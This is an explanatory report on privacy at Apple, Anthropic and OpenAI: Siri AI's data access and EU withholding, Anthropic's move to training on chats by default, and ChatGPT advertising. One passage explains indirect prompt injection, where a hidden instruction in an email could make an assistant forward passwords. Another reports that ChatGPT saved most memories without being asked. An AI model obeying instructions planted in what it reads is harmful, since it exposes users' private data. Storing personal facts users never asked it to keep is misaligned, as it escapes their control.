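Apple said in June that the new system's protections on Google Cloud would be "gradually ramping towards the complete set" during a summer preview, but it did not say which ones were missing. It promised to publish all the software, give researchers tools and access to working servers, and update its security guide later in the year.

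Some customers were using Google's machines well before that. In early July 9to5Mac's *Apple adds new popup for AI features that send data to Google* reported that features already available on iOS 26 were sending data to Google Cloud. That month InfoQ still described the new guide and the details of the research programme as plans, whereas in 2024 researchers had a guide and tools by the time the first features came out. The Next Web had noted in June that nobody had published an independent audit of the Google part. EY's audit does not cover it, because that audit ended on 30 April and examined servers with Apple's chips.

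It is unclear whether the protections were complete when iOS 27 came out on 14 September. On its privacy page of that date, Apple mentions neither the preview nor Google Cloud. In a version from December 2025, Apple had told users that Private Cloud Compute processed their data "on Apple silicon servers". By September, Apple had removed those words, which were no longer true for some requests, but it could have replaced them with a sentence about Google.

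Apple uses a popup, found by 9to5Mac, to ask users for permission before certain features send data to Google Cloud. It appeared for generating shapes in Apple's office apps on iOS 26 and for similar features in Freeform, a drawing app, on iOS 27. Cult of Mac describes it as a warning for image and shape tools. Neither outlet mentions it for questions to Siri.

Users can also switch on a log of the requests their device has sent to Private Cloud Compute, but they have less control over where those requests go. A customer asked on Apple's developer forum whether an organisation could allow only the features that run on the device. An Apple product manager replied in *Apple Intelligence Management* that Apple offers no way to do this, although organisations can turn off individual features. A device-only setting would suit people who trust their phone but not a data centre, but it would also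 make Siri AI look worse to anyone who turned it on.

### What the new Siri can see

*Inside the new Siri AI and the privacy paradox of Apple Intelligence* (Sullivan, 2026) describes a demonstration at the June conference in which a presenter asked Siri AI to plan a party for a football match. Siri looked up the schedule, searched the user's messages for a mention of coconut cookies, wrote an invitation with the recipe and prepared to send it to a group chat. Such tasks require access to mail, messages, photos and the calendar. Software on the phone called the System Orchestrator finds the relevant material and decides whether a model on the device can handle the request or a server is needed. Klosowski notes that Apple has also merged Siri with Spotlight, the phone's search function, so people now open Siri even when they only want to find an app.

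Private Cloud Compute protects this material from the people who run the servers, but it cannot stop the assistant from misusing its own access. A model receives the user's instructions and the text of an email as one stream of words. If a stranger's email contains a hidden instruction to forward the user's passwords, the model may follow it. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. It is most dangerous in an assistant that can read private data, take in text from strangers and send messages, and Siri AI can do all three. The attestation checks could all still pass during such an attack, because the server would be running exactly the software Apple published.

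The Siri app saves users' conversations and lets them return to old ones. According to Tom's Guide's *The new Siri app in iOS 27 is keeping receipts on everything*, the chats sync between a user's devices through iCloud, and users can keep them for 30 days, one year or forever. Federighi's claim that requests to Siri are "never stored" is therefore true of the servers that run the models but not of the product as a whole.

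### Siri AI and the European Union

Apple announced in June 2026 that it would not offer Siri AI on iPhones and iPads in the European Union when it released iOS 27, and gave no date for a later launch. It blamed the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law. The Act requires a company that controls a major operating system to let competitors' products use the same system features as its own products.

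Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) argued that regulators' reading of the Digital Markets Act (DMA) would force the company to give any AI assistant almost unlimited access to a phone, so that a competitor's assistant could read and send messages, buy things and operate other apps without the user's continuing control. Apple proposed an intermediary called Trusted System Agent to let other assistants safely use the same features as Siri AI. It wanted to launch Siri AI in the EU and introduce the agent gradually over 18 months. According to Apple, the European Commission, which enforces the DMA, rejected this plan and every other plan the company proposed.

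Article 6(7) of the Act answers Apple's privacy argument by letting a company take "strictly necessary and proportionate" measures to protect the integrity of its system, provided that it can justify them. Apple may therefore protect its users, but it is harder to settle whether this requires competitors to wait up to 18 months for access that Siri would have from the first day.

That wait would also have helped Apple's business, because Siri would have been the only assistant with full access to the iPhone while people were forming habits with the new generation of assistants. Apple planned to offer Siri AI to EU customers on Macs and its Vision Pro headset, which suggests that it was not mainly worried about Siri AI itself. The Commission has not designated either product's operating system under the Act, so Apple has no such duty to competitors there.

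Apple still has a serious privacy case. Prompt injection is a real danger, and it grows with every assistant that can act inside other apps. Competitors may also protect data less well once they have it, since they do not have to use anything like Private Cloud Compute. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026) does describe a comparable system that Google has built for some of its own products. Apple accepts some of this risk elsewhere. Gadget Hacks points out that at the same conference, Apple announced a way for users to send Siri queries to Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT or Grok under those providers' privacy policies. The two positions are compatible, because passing on a query that the user has chosen to send exposes much less than letting another company's software search the user's messages.

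Apple had both privacy and commercial reasons to withhold Siri AI in Europe, so it is hard to tell its motive from the decision alone. An offer to finish Trusted System Agent first, then launch Siri AI and open access to competitors on the same day, would be clearer evidence that privacy was the motive. This would protect users just as well without giving Siri a head start, but Apple's statement mentioned no such offer. Withholding Siri AI also has a commercial downside for Apple, because European customers get an iPhone without its main new feature. Apple named the law in the headline of its announcement, which encourages those customers to blame the law rather than Apple.

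## Anthropic: from not training on consumer chats to training unless users object

Until August 2025 Anthropic was the only one of six leading American chatbot developers that did not train on consumer chats by default. It then asked users to accept new terms on a screen where permission to train was already switched on. Anthropic, which describes itself as an AI safety company, gave safety as one of its reasons for the change.

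### The promise of 2024

When Anthropic released its model Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, it wrote that it would train its generative models on users' data only with their "explicit permission", and that it had not used any such data so far. Daring Fireball's *Anthropic Introduces Claude 3.5 Sonnet* (2024), a post on a blog that mostly covers Apple, quoted both statements and remarked, "Even Apple can't say that." Willison (2024) also quoted them. The statement that Anthropic had not used such data no longer appears in *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, the announcement on its website.

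That missing sentence helps show how much a developer needs its customers' conversations. In Anthropic's own test of fixing bugs and adding features to software, the new model solved 64% of the problems, compared with 38% for Claude 3 Opus. In Anthropic's published results, it matched or beat OpenAI's GPT-4o. So in mid-2024, a company could compete with the best models without training on customers' chats.

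The privacy policy of the time promised less than the announcement. Under Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* (2024), the company could train on a chat if the user had opted in or had reported it, for example with the thumbs-down button. It could also train models, including "internal generative models", on chats that its systems had flagged for safety review, without the user's explicit permission. Both statements could be true if Anthropic had not yet used this right, but a customer who read only the announcement would have expected more protection.

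### The new terms and the consent screen

Anthropic announced the change on 28 August 2025 in *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy*. If users allowed it, the company would train on chats and coding sessions from its Free, Pro and Max plans, including those in Claude Code, its programming tool, and would keep that data for five years. For users who did not allow training, the retention period would stay at 30 days. The change did not apply to businesses, governments, schools and universities on Anthropic's commercial terms, or to developers using the API.

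The 30 days start when a user deletes a chat, and the five years apply to the de-identified copies that Anthropic keeps for training. The company has shortened some retention periods. An older, undated help page, *How long do you store personal data*, listed 90 days for consumer chats and ten years for feedback, which Anthropic now keeps for five years.

The new terms covered only new or resumed chats, so Anthropic largely kept its earlier promise about existing conversations. Resumed chats are the exception. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the material the company may use includes "the entire related conversation", so a user who returned to an old chat about a divorce to ask one more question probably handed over all of it.

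Existing users saw a pop-up window. According to MacRumors' *Anthropic Will Now Train Claude on Your Chats* (2025), it was titled "Updates to Consumer Terms and Policies", and its training switch was labelled "You can help improve Claude". The Decoder's *Anthropic uses a questionable dark pattern to obtain user consent* (2025) describes a large black "Accept" button, a much smaller training switch that was already on, and a faint "Not now". Users could put off the decision until 8 October, ten days later than Anthropic had first planned. After that, they had to choose a training setting to keep using Claude.

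Pressing "Accept" both accepted the new terms, which everyone had to do to keep using the service, and confirmed the current setting of the training switch. The switch was on by default, so someone who pressed the big button in a hurry agreed to training. To refuse, users had to notice the switch, understand that they could accept the terms without it, and turn it off before pressing "Accept". A year later, Apple's request to users of Siri AI had separate buttons for sharing and for "Not Now", and no preset switch.

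The label, "You can help improve Claude", also made refusing a little uncomfortable. King and colleagues criticise OpenAI's equivalent, "Improve the model for everyone", for presenting the company's interest as the public good and playing on users' guilt. Anthropic's wording is milder, but it also mentions only the benefit.

The Decoder called the screen a dark pattern, a design that steers people towards a choice they might not otherwise make. It argued that the screen broke the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, under which a box ticked in advance does not count as consent. That is a strong objection if Anthropic relies on consent, but the GDPR also allows other legal grounds. One is "legitimate interest", under which a company must weigh its purpose against people's rights but does not need their agreement. Anthropic's 2024 policy listed this ground for training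 on de-identified chats. *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) presents the new terms alongside a similar appeal to a legitimate interest in making sure AI has a positive effect on society. On that ground, the legal dispute is mainly about whether Anthropic's purpose outweighs its users' rights.

### "Choice", opt-in and opt-out

Anthropic told users it was giving them "the choice to allow their data to be used". In its log of changes, *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, the company likewise writes that it may use chats "if you choose to allow us to". Wheeler of the Open Terms Archive, a project that records changes to online services' terms, described the change as a move from opt-in to opt-out.

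Anthropic's legal text supports Wheeler. ConductAtlas, another service that tracks such documents, has compared the policies that took effect in January and July 2026. Both allow Anthropic to train on consumer chats "unless you opt out through your account settings". Even specialists confuse the terms. King and colleagues say in a footnote that Anthropic moved from opt-out to opt-in, although they describe the change correctly in their main text.

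Anthropic's term for the change still has some basis, because the company put the question to every existing user who kept using Claude. OpenAI, as The Decoder notes, had trained by default from the start and left people to find the setting. Stanford CIS's *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot* calls Anthropic's move "a quiet change", which seems unfair given that the company published an announcement, emailed its users and showed them a pop-up. But "opt-out" is more informative, because Anthropic trains on the chats of users who accept the terms and change nothing else. Anthropic could have asked everyone the same question with the switch off, so that only users who wanted to agree would have turned it on.

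### What remains after opting out

Turning the switch off does not keep every chat out of training. The table compares the June 2024 and July 2026 policies.

| Type of consumer chat | June 2024 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | Used for training only if the user opted in | May be used unless the user opts out |
| Flagged for safety review | May be used to detect and act on rule-breaking, including by training models for the safety team | Will be used to detect harmful content, enforce policies or advance AI safety research, even after an opt-out |
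| Reported by the user, for example through a rating | May be used | Will be used, even after an opt-out |

A user who opts out today therefore has nearly the same protection every user had in 2024, though flagged chats are somewhat less protected. Anthropic does a great deal of "AI safety research", so that purpose could cover many uses of those chats. Classifiers also flag some chats by mistake, so a novelist's question about how a poisoner might escape detection could be used for training without the novelist's agreement.

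Anthropic made a smaller edit in July 2026. According to ConductAtlas, the opt-out previously applied to using chats to "train our models and improve our Services", and now applies to using them to "train and improve Anthropic AI models". Under a literal reading, it no longer covers studying chats to improve other parts of the product. Anthropic may only have wanted to make the sentence clearer, but it left the edit out of its summary of the July changes. The most recent change in ConductAtlas's record, from September 2026, concerns residents of South Korea.

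Even with the switch on, Anthropic does not train on incognito chats, or on files in connected services such as Google Drive unless the user copies their text into the conversation. It does train on data it collects through Claude for Chrome, its browser extension. As at OpenAI, rating an answer makes the whole conversation available for training.

According to Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?*, the company removes the link between a chat and the user's account before training on it, and uses tools to filter or obscure sensitive data. It also trains Claude not to repeat personal details from its training data. These steps lower the risk that a stranger will learn something about the user from Claude. They work less well for a chat whose details identify its author, such as a description of a rare illness in a small town, because removing the account link doesn't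 remove those details.

### Why Anthropic wanted the chats

Anthropic said it made the change mainly because chats would help future models with coding, analysis and reasoning, and would make its systems for detecting harmful content more accurate and less likely to flag harmless conversations.

Coding sessions show why real use is valuable for training. A programmer asks Claude for a fix and runs what it proposes. If the fix fails, the programmer pastes in the error message and Claude tries again. The record then contains a realistic problem, a wrong answer, evidence that it was wrong, and often a right answer. Paying people to write such examples would be expensive.

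Anthropic did not mention competitors in its announcement, but heise's *Opt-out required* (2025) interpreted the decision as a response to intense competition. This is plausible because the other large developers were already training models on customer data, and Anthropic, which keeps Claude free of advertising, benefits from chats mainly by using them to improve its models. However, this explanation is inferred from the company's situation, and nobody has published internal documents that would confirm it.

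The safety reason deserves to be taken seriously, because a classifier that has never seen real misuse will be poor at recognising it. An invented example shows which chats it needs. Suppose that 1,000 of a million chats are harmful, and that the classifier flags 90% of the harmful chats and 0.1% of the harmless ones. It then flags

900 + 999 = 1,899 chats.

Slightly more than half of the 1,899 flagged chats are false alarms. Reviewers can pick them out and use them to train a classifier that flags fewer innocent people. Anthropic could already do this under its 2024 policy, because these chats are all flagged. The other 100 harmful chats are among the 998,101 that the classifier did not flag, or about one in 10,000. To find them, the company has to look at chats that nothing has marked as suspicious, and wider permission helps with that.

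Even so, the training switch is an odd way to find misuse that classifiers miss. Careful fraudsters, whose methods a classifier is most likely to miss, can turn it off. A rule that let Anthropic use a sample of everyone's chats for safety work alone would catch more of them and would not require anyone to help improve Claude's coding. Anthropic could also have offered two switches, with safety on and general training off. That would have complicated the screen, and the two purposes overlap, since teaching Claude to refuse to write a scam is both a safety measure and ordinary model training. But with a single switch, users who wanted to help only with safety had to agree to general training too.

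Safety does not explain the five-year retention period either. When Anthropic began requiring data retention for its most capable models in June 2026, solely for safety, it chose 30 days. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) gives an example of the misuse the company wanted to catch, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping one will work. By default, no employee can read the stored text. A small group of approved reviewers can read it in limited cases, such as when automated systems flag something, and a log they cannot alter records each access.

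Training a classifier takes more history than spotting an attack in progress, so 30 days may be too short for training. But Anthropic already kept flagged chats for two years before the 2025 change. According to heise, Anthropic explained the five-year period by saying that models released in 2025 had begun development 18 to 24 months earlier, and that keeping the data consistent over time makes a model's behaviour more stable. Five years covers between two and a half and just over three such cycles, so the company can use the same chats for several generations of Claude. It is reasonable for a developer to want this, and de-identification makes the long period less risky, but the reason is mostly commercial and the safety argument adds little to it.

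### The Stanford study of six developers

Anthropic changed its terms just before King and colleagues at Stanford published their comparison of six American developers, and the researchers revised it to include the new terms. They chose Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI because all six belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for AI safety. By some estimates, the six held nearly 90% of the American chatbot market.

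The researchers began with each company's main privacy policy as of May 2025 and followed its links. They also opened an account with each chatbot to find the documents a new user would see. In all, they collected 28 documents, at least six of them from OpenAI. They sorted the contents by hand rather than with language models because they worried about errors. Their categories came mainly from California's consumer privacy law, and a second member of the team checked each person's work.

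The paper is right to say only that all six companies "appear" to train on consumer chats by default, because a company may do less than its policy permits. The documents were also hard to use, because nearly every company described some of its practices only on secondary pages that few customers would find.

The researchers concluded that four of the six companies appear to train on minors' chats. Google trains on teenagers' chats only if they opt in. Amazon, Meta and OpenAI did not describe separate treatment for teenagers, so the researchers inferred that these companies treat teenagers' chats like adults'. The evidence on Amazon is especially thin, because the researchers report in one place that it accepts users from the age of 13 and in another that it does not. Microsoft excludes signed-in users under 18 from training. Anthropic bars under-18s from Claude, but it did not check new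 users' ages when the researchers looked.

The study also found that four companies appear to train on customers' data from their other products, although its detailed comparison marks only Google, Meta and Microsoft. Microsoft listed its search engine Bing, its news site MSN and people's interactions with advertisements as sources. Meta listed posts, photos and captions, but not private messages. These uses are harder to anticipate than training on chats, because someone who posts a holiday photo on a social network may never have opened the company's chatbot.

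All six companies seemed to keep at least some chat data indefinitely, mostly for safety investigations or quality checks. The researchers found broader indefinite retention of chats at Amazon, Meta and OpenAI. Meta said it kept information "as long as we need it", which gives customers no limit they can check. Only Microsoft described removing details such as names, phone numbers and addresses from chats before training.

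The defaults that can be checked against newer evidence had not become more protective by late 2026. *Your Data Are Training AI, and Silence Counted as Yes*, a newsletter guide to privacy settings by theslowai, is the table's source for Meta. The entries for Amazon and Microsoft still come from the Stanford study.

| Assistant | Training on consumer chats by default | How a user can refuse | Latest evidence |
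|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Yes | Switch in settings | 2026 |
| ChatGPT | Yes, on personal plans | Switch in settings | 2026 |
| Gemini | Yes | Turn off Keep Activity | 2026 |
| Meta AI | Yes | No switch; objection form in the UK and EU | 2026 |
| Copilot | Yes | Opt-out setting | 2025 |
| Amazon Nova | Apparently yes, from a notice in the chat window | No clear method | 2025 |
| Siri AI | No | Choose "Not Now" when asked | 2026 |

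King and colleagues want lawmakers to require opt-in for all of these services. A developer that adopted it alone would give up data that its competitors kept collecting, which was Anthropic's position until 2025. A legal requirement would apply to every developer, so none would fall behind by asking users for permission.

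## OpenAI: advertising in ChatGPT and the promise of private conversations

OpenAI had trained on consumer chats by default from the start, a decision Anthropic made only in August 2025. In February 2026, OpenAI also began using people's conversations to sell advertising, and it promised that advertisers would not see the conversations.

### From "last resort" to 89 countries

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said at Harvard's Memorial Church on 1 May 2024 (Harvard Magazine, 2024) that he hated ads and that they "fundamentally misalign a user's incentives with the company providing the service", according to DT Next's *For whose sake*. Search Engine Land also quotes him calling ads a "last resort" and the mixture of ads and AI "uniquely unsettling". He later softened, saying there was probably "some cool ad product" that would benefit users, although he did not yet know what it was.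 Altman had never promised to avoid advertising, so OpenAI broke no commitment when it changed course. Tangermann, in *Sam Altman Is Spiraling*, links the change to slowing growth in paid subscriptions while the company was losing billions of dollars every quarter.

OpenAI announced its plans on 16 January 2026. In OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), Fidji Simo, the head of its applications business, set out five principles:

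- Advertising serves the company's mission by making AI more accessible.
- Ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers, and OpenAI labels them clearly.
- OpenAI keeps conversations private from advertisers and never sells them user data.
- Users can turn off personalisation, clear the data used for ads, and always find some way to avoid ads.
- OpenAI does not try to maximise time spent in ChatGPT, and it puts users' trust ahead of revenue.

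The test began in the United States on 9 February for logged-in adults on the Free plan and on Go, which costs $8 a month. OpenAI said it would not show ads to people it knew or predicted to be under 18, or near sensitive topics such as health, mental health or politics.

OpenAI widened its description of the data it would use for ads between the two announcements. In January it planned to start with ads relevant to the current conversation. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the February test also drew on past chats and earlier interactions with ads. This did not contradict the January principles, which had mentioned personalisation, but few readers of the January plan would have expected OpenAI to use their old chats from the first day.

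The business then grew quickly. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Advertising to More Markets After US Pilot* cites Reuters for the March figures in the table. The August and October figures come from OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) and *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, except for the August advertiser count, which comes from The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reports what OpenAI's finance chief said in December.

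| 2026 | Countries | Advertisers | Annualised revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late March | 1 | Over 600 | Over $100 million |
| End of August | Over 40 | About 20,000 | $1 billion |
| 21 October | 89 | Over 100,000 | No figure given |
| Early December | No figure given | No figure given | $3 billion, up from $2 billion before the holiday season |

Annualised revenue is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, so the December figure owes a lot to Cyber Monday, one of the busiest shopping days of the year. Actual revenue for 2026 will be much lower. Suppose OpenAI had earned at a rate of $1 billion a year from the launch until the end of August, $2 billion from then until Cyber Monday, and $3 billion for the rest of the year. It would have taken in about

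$0.56 billion + $0.49 billion + $0.26 billion = $1.3 billion.

This figure is probably too high, because the rate was still climbing in each period. Even so, it is about half of the $2.5 billion that OpenAI expected in April, according to The Daily Upside, and less than 4% of the roughly $35 billion in total revenue the company projects for the year. Advertising is still a small business for OpenAI, but it could become a very large one because 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week.

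### How ChatGPT chooses an advertisement

Someone who asks ChatGPT for help with a dinner party may see an ad for a grocery service below the answer. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes how the ad gets there:

1. The ad system turns the context of the chat into search queries and embeddings, and looks for ads that match them.
2. A language model interprets the chat and nominates candidates.
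3. Filters check each candidate's relevance and the chance that the user will engage with it. They also apply OpenAI's policies and the advertiser's targeting rules and budget.
4. An auction decides which ad appears and what the advertiser pays.
5. A last check can block an ad that seems inappropriate or arrives too late. Another model writes a neutral introduction, and the ad appears below the reply.

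The ad system runs separately from the model that writes the answer, which supports OpenAI's claim that ads do not influence answers. But the ad system still has to process the conversation to select ads.

In February OpenAI said that if several advertisers qualified, it would show the most relevant ad first. By October, its help page *Ads in ChatGPT* also listed advertisers' bids as a factor. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) describes the mechanism as a relevance-weighted, second-price auction. In a standard auction of this kind, the system multiplies each bid by a measure of relevance, and the winner pays just enough to beat the runner-up.

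An invented example shows why past chats are worth money. Suppose each ad's score is its bid multiplied by its relevance, measured as the chance of a click. A meal-kit company bids $4 per click and has a 2% chance of getting one, so its score is 8 cents. A grocer bids $3 and has a 4% chance, so its score is 12 cents and it wins. To match the runner-up's 8 cents, the grocer pays 0.08 / 0.04 = $2 per click, and OpenAI earns an average of 8 cents each time it shows the ad. Now suppose past chats help the system find bidders offering the same amounts whose ads are twice as likely to get a click. The scores double to 16 and 24 cents. The winner still pays $2 per click, but OpenAI now earns an average of 16 cents per showing. A smaller improvement in the match would add less revenue, but OpenAI would still have a reason to use past chats.

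Users can switch off some of the signals. The table follows OpenAI's help page.

| Signal | How a Free or Go user can stop OpenAI from using it for ads |
|---|---|
| Current chat | No switch while ads are on; Temporary Chats show no ads |
| General location and language | No switch while ads are on |
| Past chats and memories | Turn off "Past chats and memory", or personalisation as a whole |
| Ads the user has viewed, hidden or clicked, and topics inferred from them | Turn off personalisation; deleting the stored data clears what OpenAI has so far |

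Turning off personalisation does not stop OpenAI from using the current conversation. When a user deletes their ad data, OpenAI stops using it for ads but may take up to 30 days to remove it from its servers.

The default setting for personalised ads seems to depend on where the user lives. OpenAI said that its American test included the use of past chats and that users could manage personalisation, which suggests it was on unless they turned it off. In late August, as ads were about to reach much of Europe, Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* reported that OpenAI would ask users to opt in before personalised ads began. This probably refers to Europe, because personalised ads are not initially available in the European Economic Area or Switzerland, according to OpenAI's help page.

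Memories are the least visible of these signals. ChatGPT can save facts about a user, such as a child's age or a planned move, and bring them up in later chats. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) examined 7,051 updates to ChatGPT's memory and found that users had asked for only 4.64% of them. ChatGPT made the rest by itself from ordinary conversation. In its guide to the feature, OpenAI told users, "You're in control of what ChatGPT remembers". Users can delete memories, but ChatGPT may use the stored ones to select ads, including those users never asked it to keep.

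### What OpenAI promises about conversations

OpenAI promises that advertisers do not see ChatGPT conversations, but it does not promise to avoid using them for advertising. It says advertisers never receive chats, chat history, memories, names, email addresses, precise locations or IP addresses, and get only totals such as views and clicks. OpenAI's own ad system uses the current conversation every time it selects an ad.

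OpenAI's full principle is that it keeps conversations private "from advertisers", but its shorter versions leave out that qualification. In February, OpenAI told users that "conversations stay private", and an illustration in the same announcement had the heading "Your chats stay private". Someone who read only those words could easily conclude that chats play no part in advertising.

OpenAI's promise not to sell transcripts is valuable because users would permanently lose control of any that were sold, and any number of companies could combine them with other records. When OpenAI matches ads to conversations itself, the text stays with a company that already has it.

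A click on an ad can still reveal something about the user, because advertisers may supply "context hints", descriptions of the conversations in which they want to appear. For example, a removal firm could ask for chats about moving out after a separation. OpenAI would tell the firm only how many people clicked, but anyone who reached the firm's website through that ad would probably have discussed a separation. Advertisers can infer more if they are allowed to target more narrowly. OpenAI has promised guardrails against narrow targeting, and its ban on ads near sensitive topics rules out many of the worst cases.

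Users can also send messages to advertisers. In September OpenAI began testing Sponsored Agents, which it announced in *Reimagining advertising with AI*. These let a user who has clicked an ad chat with an agent sponsored by the business. OpenAI's help page says that when a user messages an advertiser through an ad, the advertiser sees only those messages. That rule seems reasonable, provided that users notice when they have moved from ChatGPT to a business's agent.

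Advertisers also send data to OpenAI for conversion tracking, which *Tracking Conversations* (2026) explains as finding out what a user does after seeing an ad. OpenAI offers two tools for this, Pixel and Conversions API. A pixel is code on the advertiser's website that reports visits or purchases. According to *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026), partners such as LiveRamp now make it easier for advertisers to send such records from their existing systems. OpenAI can therefore learn what some people buy elsewhere, and its promise about what advertisers see does not cover this. Its help page says that it selects ads using information that "stays within ChatGPT", and the list of user signals there does not mention purchases. Yet most campaigns now use bidding based either on clicks or on outcomes such as sales, and OpenAI calls its conversion tools important for optimising them.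 OpenAI may use the purchase data only to improve its general predictions, without building a record of each person's shopping, but users would need a clearer explanation to know.

### What the early results show

On 26 March, 45 days after the test began, OpenAI said that ads had had "no impact on consumer trust metrics", that users dismissed few of them, and that the ads were becoming more relevant. At the end of August it said its measures of trust, relevance and overall experience had remained strong. It published no figures or methods either time.

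To assess the claim about trust, outsiders would need to know what OpenAI asked, how many people answered, and how their answers compared with those of similar users who saw no ads. The number of people matters because small surveys can miss real changes. Suppose that 70% of people without ads say they trust ChatGPT. If OpenAI surveyed 1,000 people with ads and 1,000 without, chance alone could produce a gap of 4 percentage points, so the survey could miss a real fall of that size. With a million people in each group, chance could produce a gap of only about 0.1 points, so a finding of "no impact" would be much stronger.

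Low dismissal rates are weaker evidence of trust. Hiding an ad means opening a menu, and many people scroll past instead. Those who dislike ads most may have moved to a paid plan or left, so they would no longer be counted. The results also don't show whether users understood how OpenAI chose the ads. OpenAI could test trust better by leaving a random group of free users without ads and comparing, over a year or more, how much people with and without ads tell ChatGPT about their money, work and families.

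Outside researchers have begun to study advertising in ChatGPT. *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026) examined who sees ads on the free and low-cost plans. But only OpenAI can assign ads at random and measure their effects.

### Zoë Hitzig's objection

Zoë Hitzig, who spent two years at OpenAI helping to shape how it built and priced its models, resigned in the week the test began. In a New York Times essay explaining her decision, reprinted by DT Next, she argues that advertising based on people's conversations with ChatGPT could manipulate them in ways that nobody yet understands well enough to prevent. People have told ChatGPT about their medical fears, their relationships and their beliefs about God, partly because they thought they were talking to something with no hidden agenda. Hitzig does not think advertising is wrong in itself,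 and accepts that it can help pay for an expensive technology.

Hitzig expected the first ads to follow OpenAI's principles. She worried about later ones, because the company was building a business that gave it strong incentives to override its own rules. She cited the precedent of Facebook, which once promised users control of their data and a vote on policy changes, then gradually abandoned those commitments under pressure from its advertising business. She also pointed to reports that OpenAI already optimised ChatGPT for daily active users. OpenAI promises only that it does not optimise for time spent, so optimising for daily active users would not break the wording of the promise, though it would fit the principle badly.

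Events in the ten months since then offer some support for her argument. OpenAI first showed ads to logged-in users, but by May advertisers in the United States could also reach people who had not logged in, according to Digiday's *‘Expand thoughtfully’*. By August, OpenAI had added geographic targeting, conversion tracking and custom audiences, according to its *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026). In online advertising, a custom audience is usually a group the advertiser defines, for instance by supplying a customer list. In October, OpenAI announced a test of picture ads that appear while ChatGPT generates an image. It has also signed deals with two advertising technology companies, Magnite and PubMatic, to fill unused ad space, according to The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space*.

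None of these changes clearly breaks a principle, so Hitzig's prediction that OpenAI would override its rules has not come true so far. OpenAI has expanded its advertising within those rules, which permit a lot. For example, the promise to keep chats from advertisers does not limit how much OpenAI may infer from those chats.

Hitzig proposed three alternatives. Businesses that use AI to replace expensive labour could pay a surcharge that subsidises free access. A company that does run ads could give binding authority over the use of conversations to a board of independent experts and users' representatives. Or a cooperative with a legal duty to its members could control the data, as the Swiss cooperative MIDATA does with health records. The board would address her worry most directly, because OpenAI could no longer rewrite its principles alone. But OpenAI would have to give up control of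 a fast-growing business, which it seems unlikely to do without pressure from a regulator.

### Anthropic's refusal and the case for access

On 4 February 2026, five days before OpenAI's test began, Anthropic promised in *Claude is a space to think* to keep Claude free of advertising. The company ruled out sponsored links beside conversations, answers influenced by advertisers, and product placements that users had not asked for. It argued, for example, that if a user cannot sleep, an assistant without ads would explore stress, habits and other causes, while one with ads would also have a reason to look for something to sell.

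OpenAI keeps ads separate from answers, which addresses part of that objection. Anthropic argued that even separate ads would reward a company for keeping people in the app longer, when the most helpful conversation may be short. It also expected advertising to spread as a company built it into its revenue targets. Hitzig made a similar argument.

Anthropic also ran commercials mocking chatbots that slip advertising into their advice. Reece (2026) quotes Altman's response: "we would obviously never run ads in the way Anthropic depicts them". His objection was fair, since OpenAI's principles forbid putting advertising into ChatGPT's advice.

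OpenAI's main argument for ads is that they pay for wide access. Sarah Friar, its finance chief, made this case at Davos in January. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CFO Defends Ads in ChatGPT as ‘Strong Business Model’* (2026) quotes her saying that OpenAI's mission was to benefit humanity, "not for the benefit of humanity who can pay". The argument, which OpenAI repeated when it launched the test, is a serious one. Anthropic earns money from business contracts and subscriptions and has far fewer free users, so it gives up less by refusing ads. It acknowledged that other companies might reasonably decide differently.

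The need to fund free access is a good reason to show ads, but a weaker reason to use past chats to choose them. OpenAI can sell ads based on the current conversation alone, as it does for users who turn personalisation off. Using past chats and memories presumably brings in extra money, but OpenAI has not said how much, so outsiders cannot judge how much free access depends on it.

Anthropic's promise has limits too. It is a policy statement, and the company says only that it will be open about its reasons if it ever has to revisit the policy. Although Anthropic shows no ads, it trains on users' chats unless they object.

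ChatGPT shows no ads to Plus and Pro subscribers or to business and education accounts. Go subscribers see ads even though they pay. People on the Free plan can turn ads off if they accept fewer messages and lose some tools, such as image generation, but Go subscribers would have to return to the Free plan to do the same. People who can afford Plus or Pro can therefore keep their chats from being used for ads, while those who can't must accept either the ads or a worse product.

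### When a court wants the chats

Like advertisers, The New York Times and other news publishers suing OpenAI for copyright infringement are interested in ChatGPT conversations. They wanted evidence of ChatGPT reproducing their articles, and feared that OpenAI was deleting some of it whenever a user deleted a chat.

On 13 May 2025, Ona Wang, a federal magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve deleted chats, which it usually erased within 30 days. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds, but Sidney Stein, a district judge, upheld the order in June. After 26 September 2025, OpenAI no longer had to preserve newly deleted chats, but it still had to keep those it had already saved.

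In November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to give the publishers' lawyers a sample of 20 million consumer chats, after removing identifying details. OpenAI had proposed a sample of that size when the publishers asked for 120 million, but it later wanted to hand over only the chats that a search showed to be relevant, arguing that more than 99.99% of the sample had nothing to do with the case. Stein upheld this order too, in January 2026. A protective order restricts who may read the chats and for what purpose, so the publishers cannot print them. Even so, people who had confided in ChatGPT had not expected a newspaper's lawyers to be able to read their chats.

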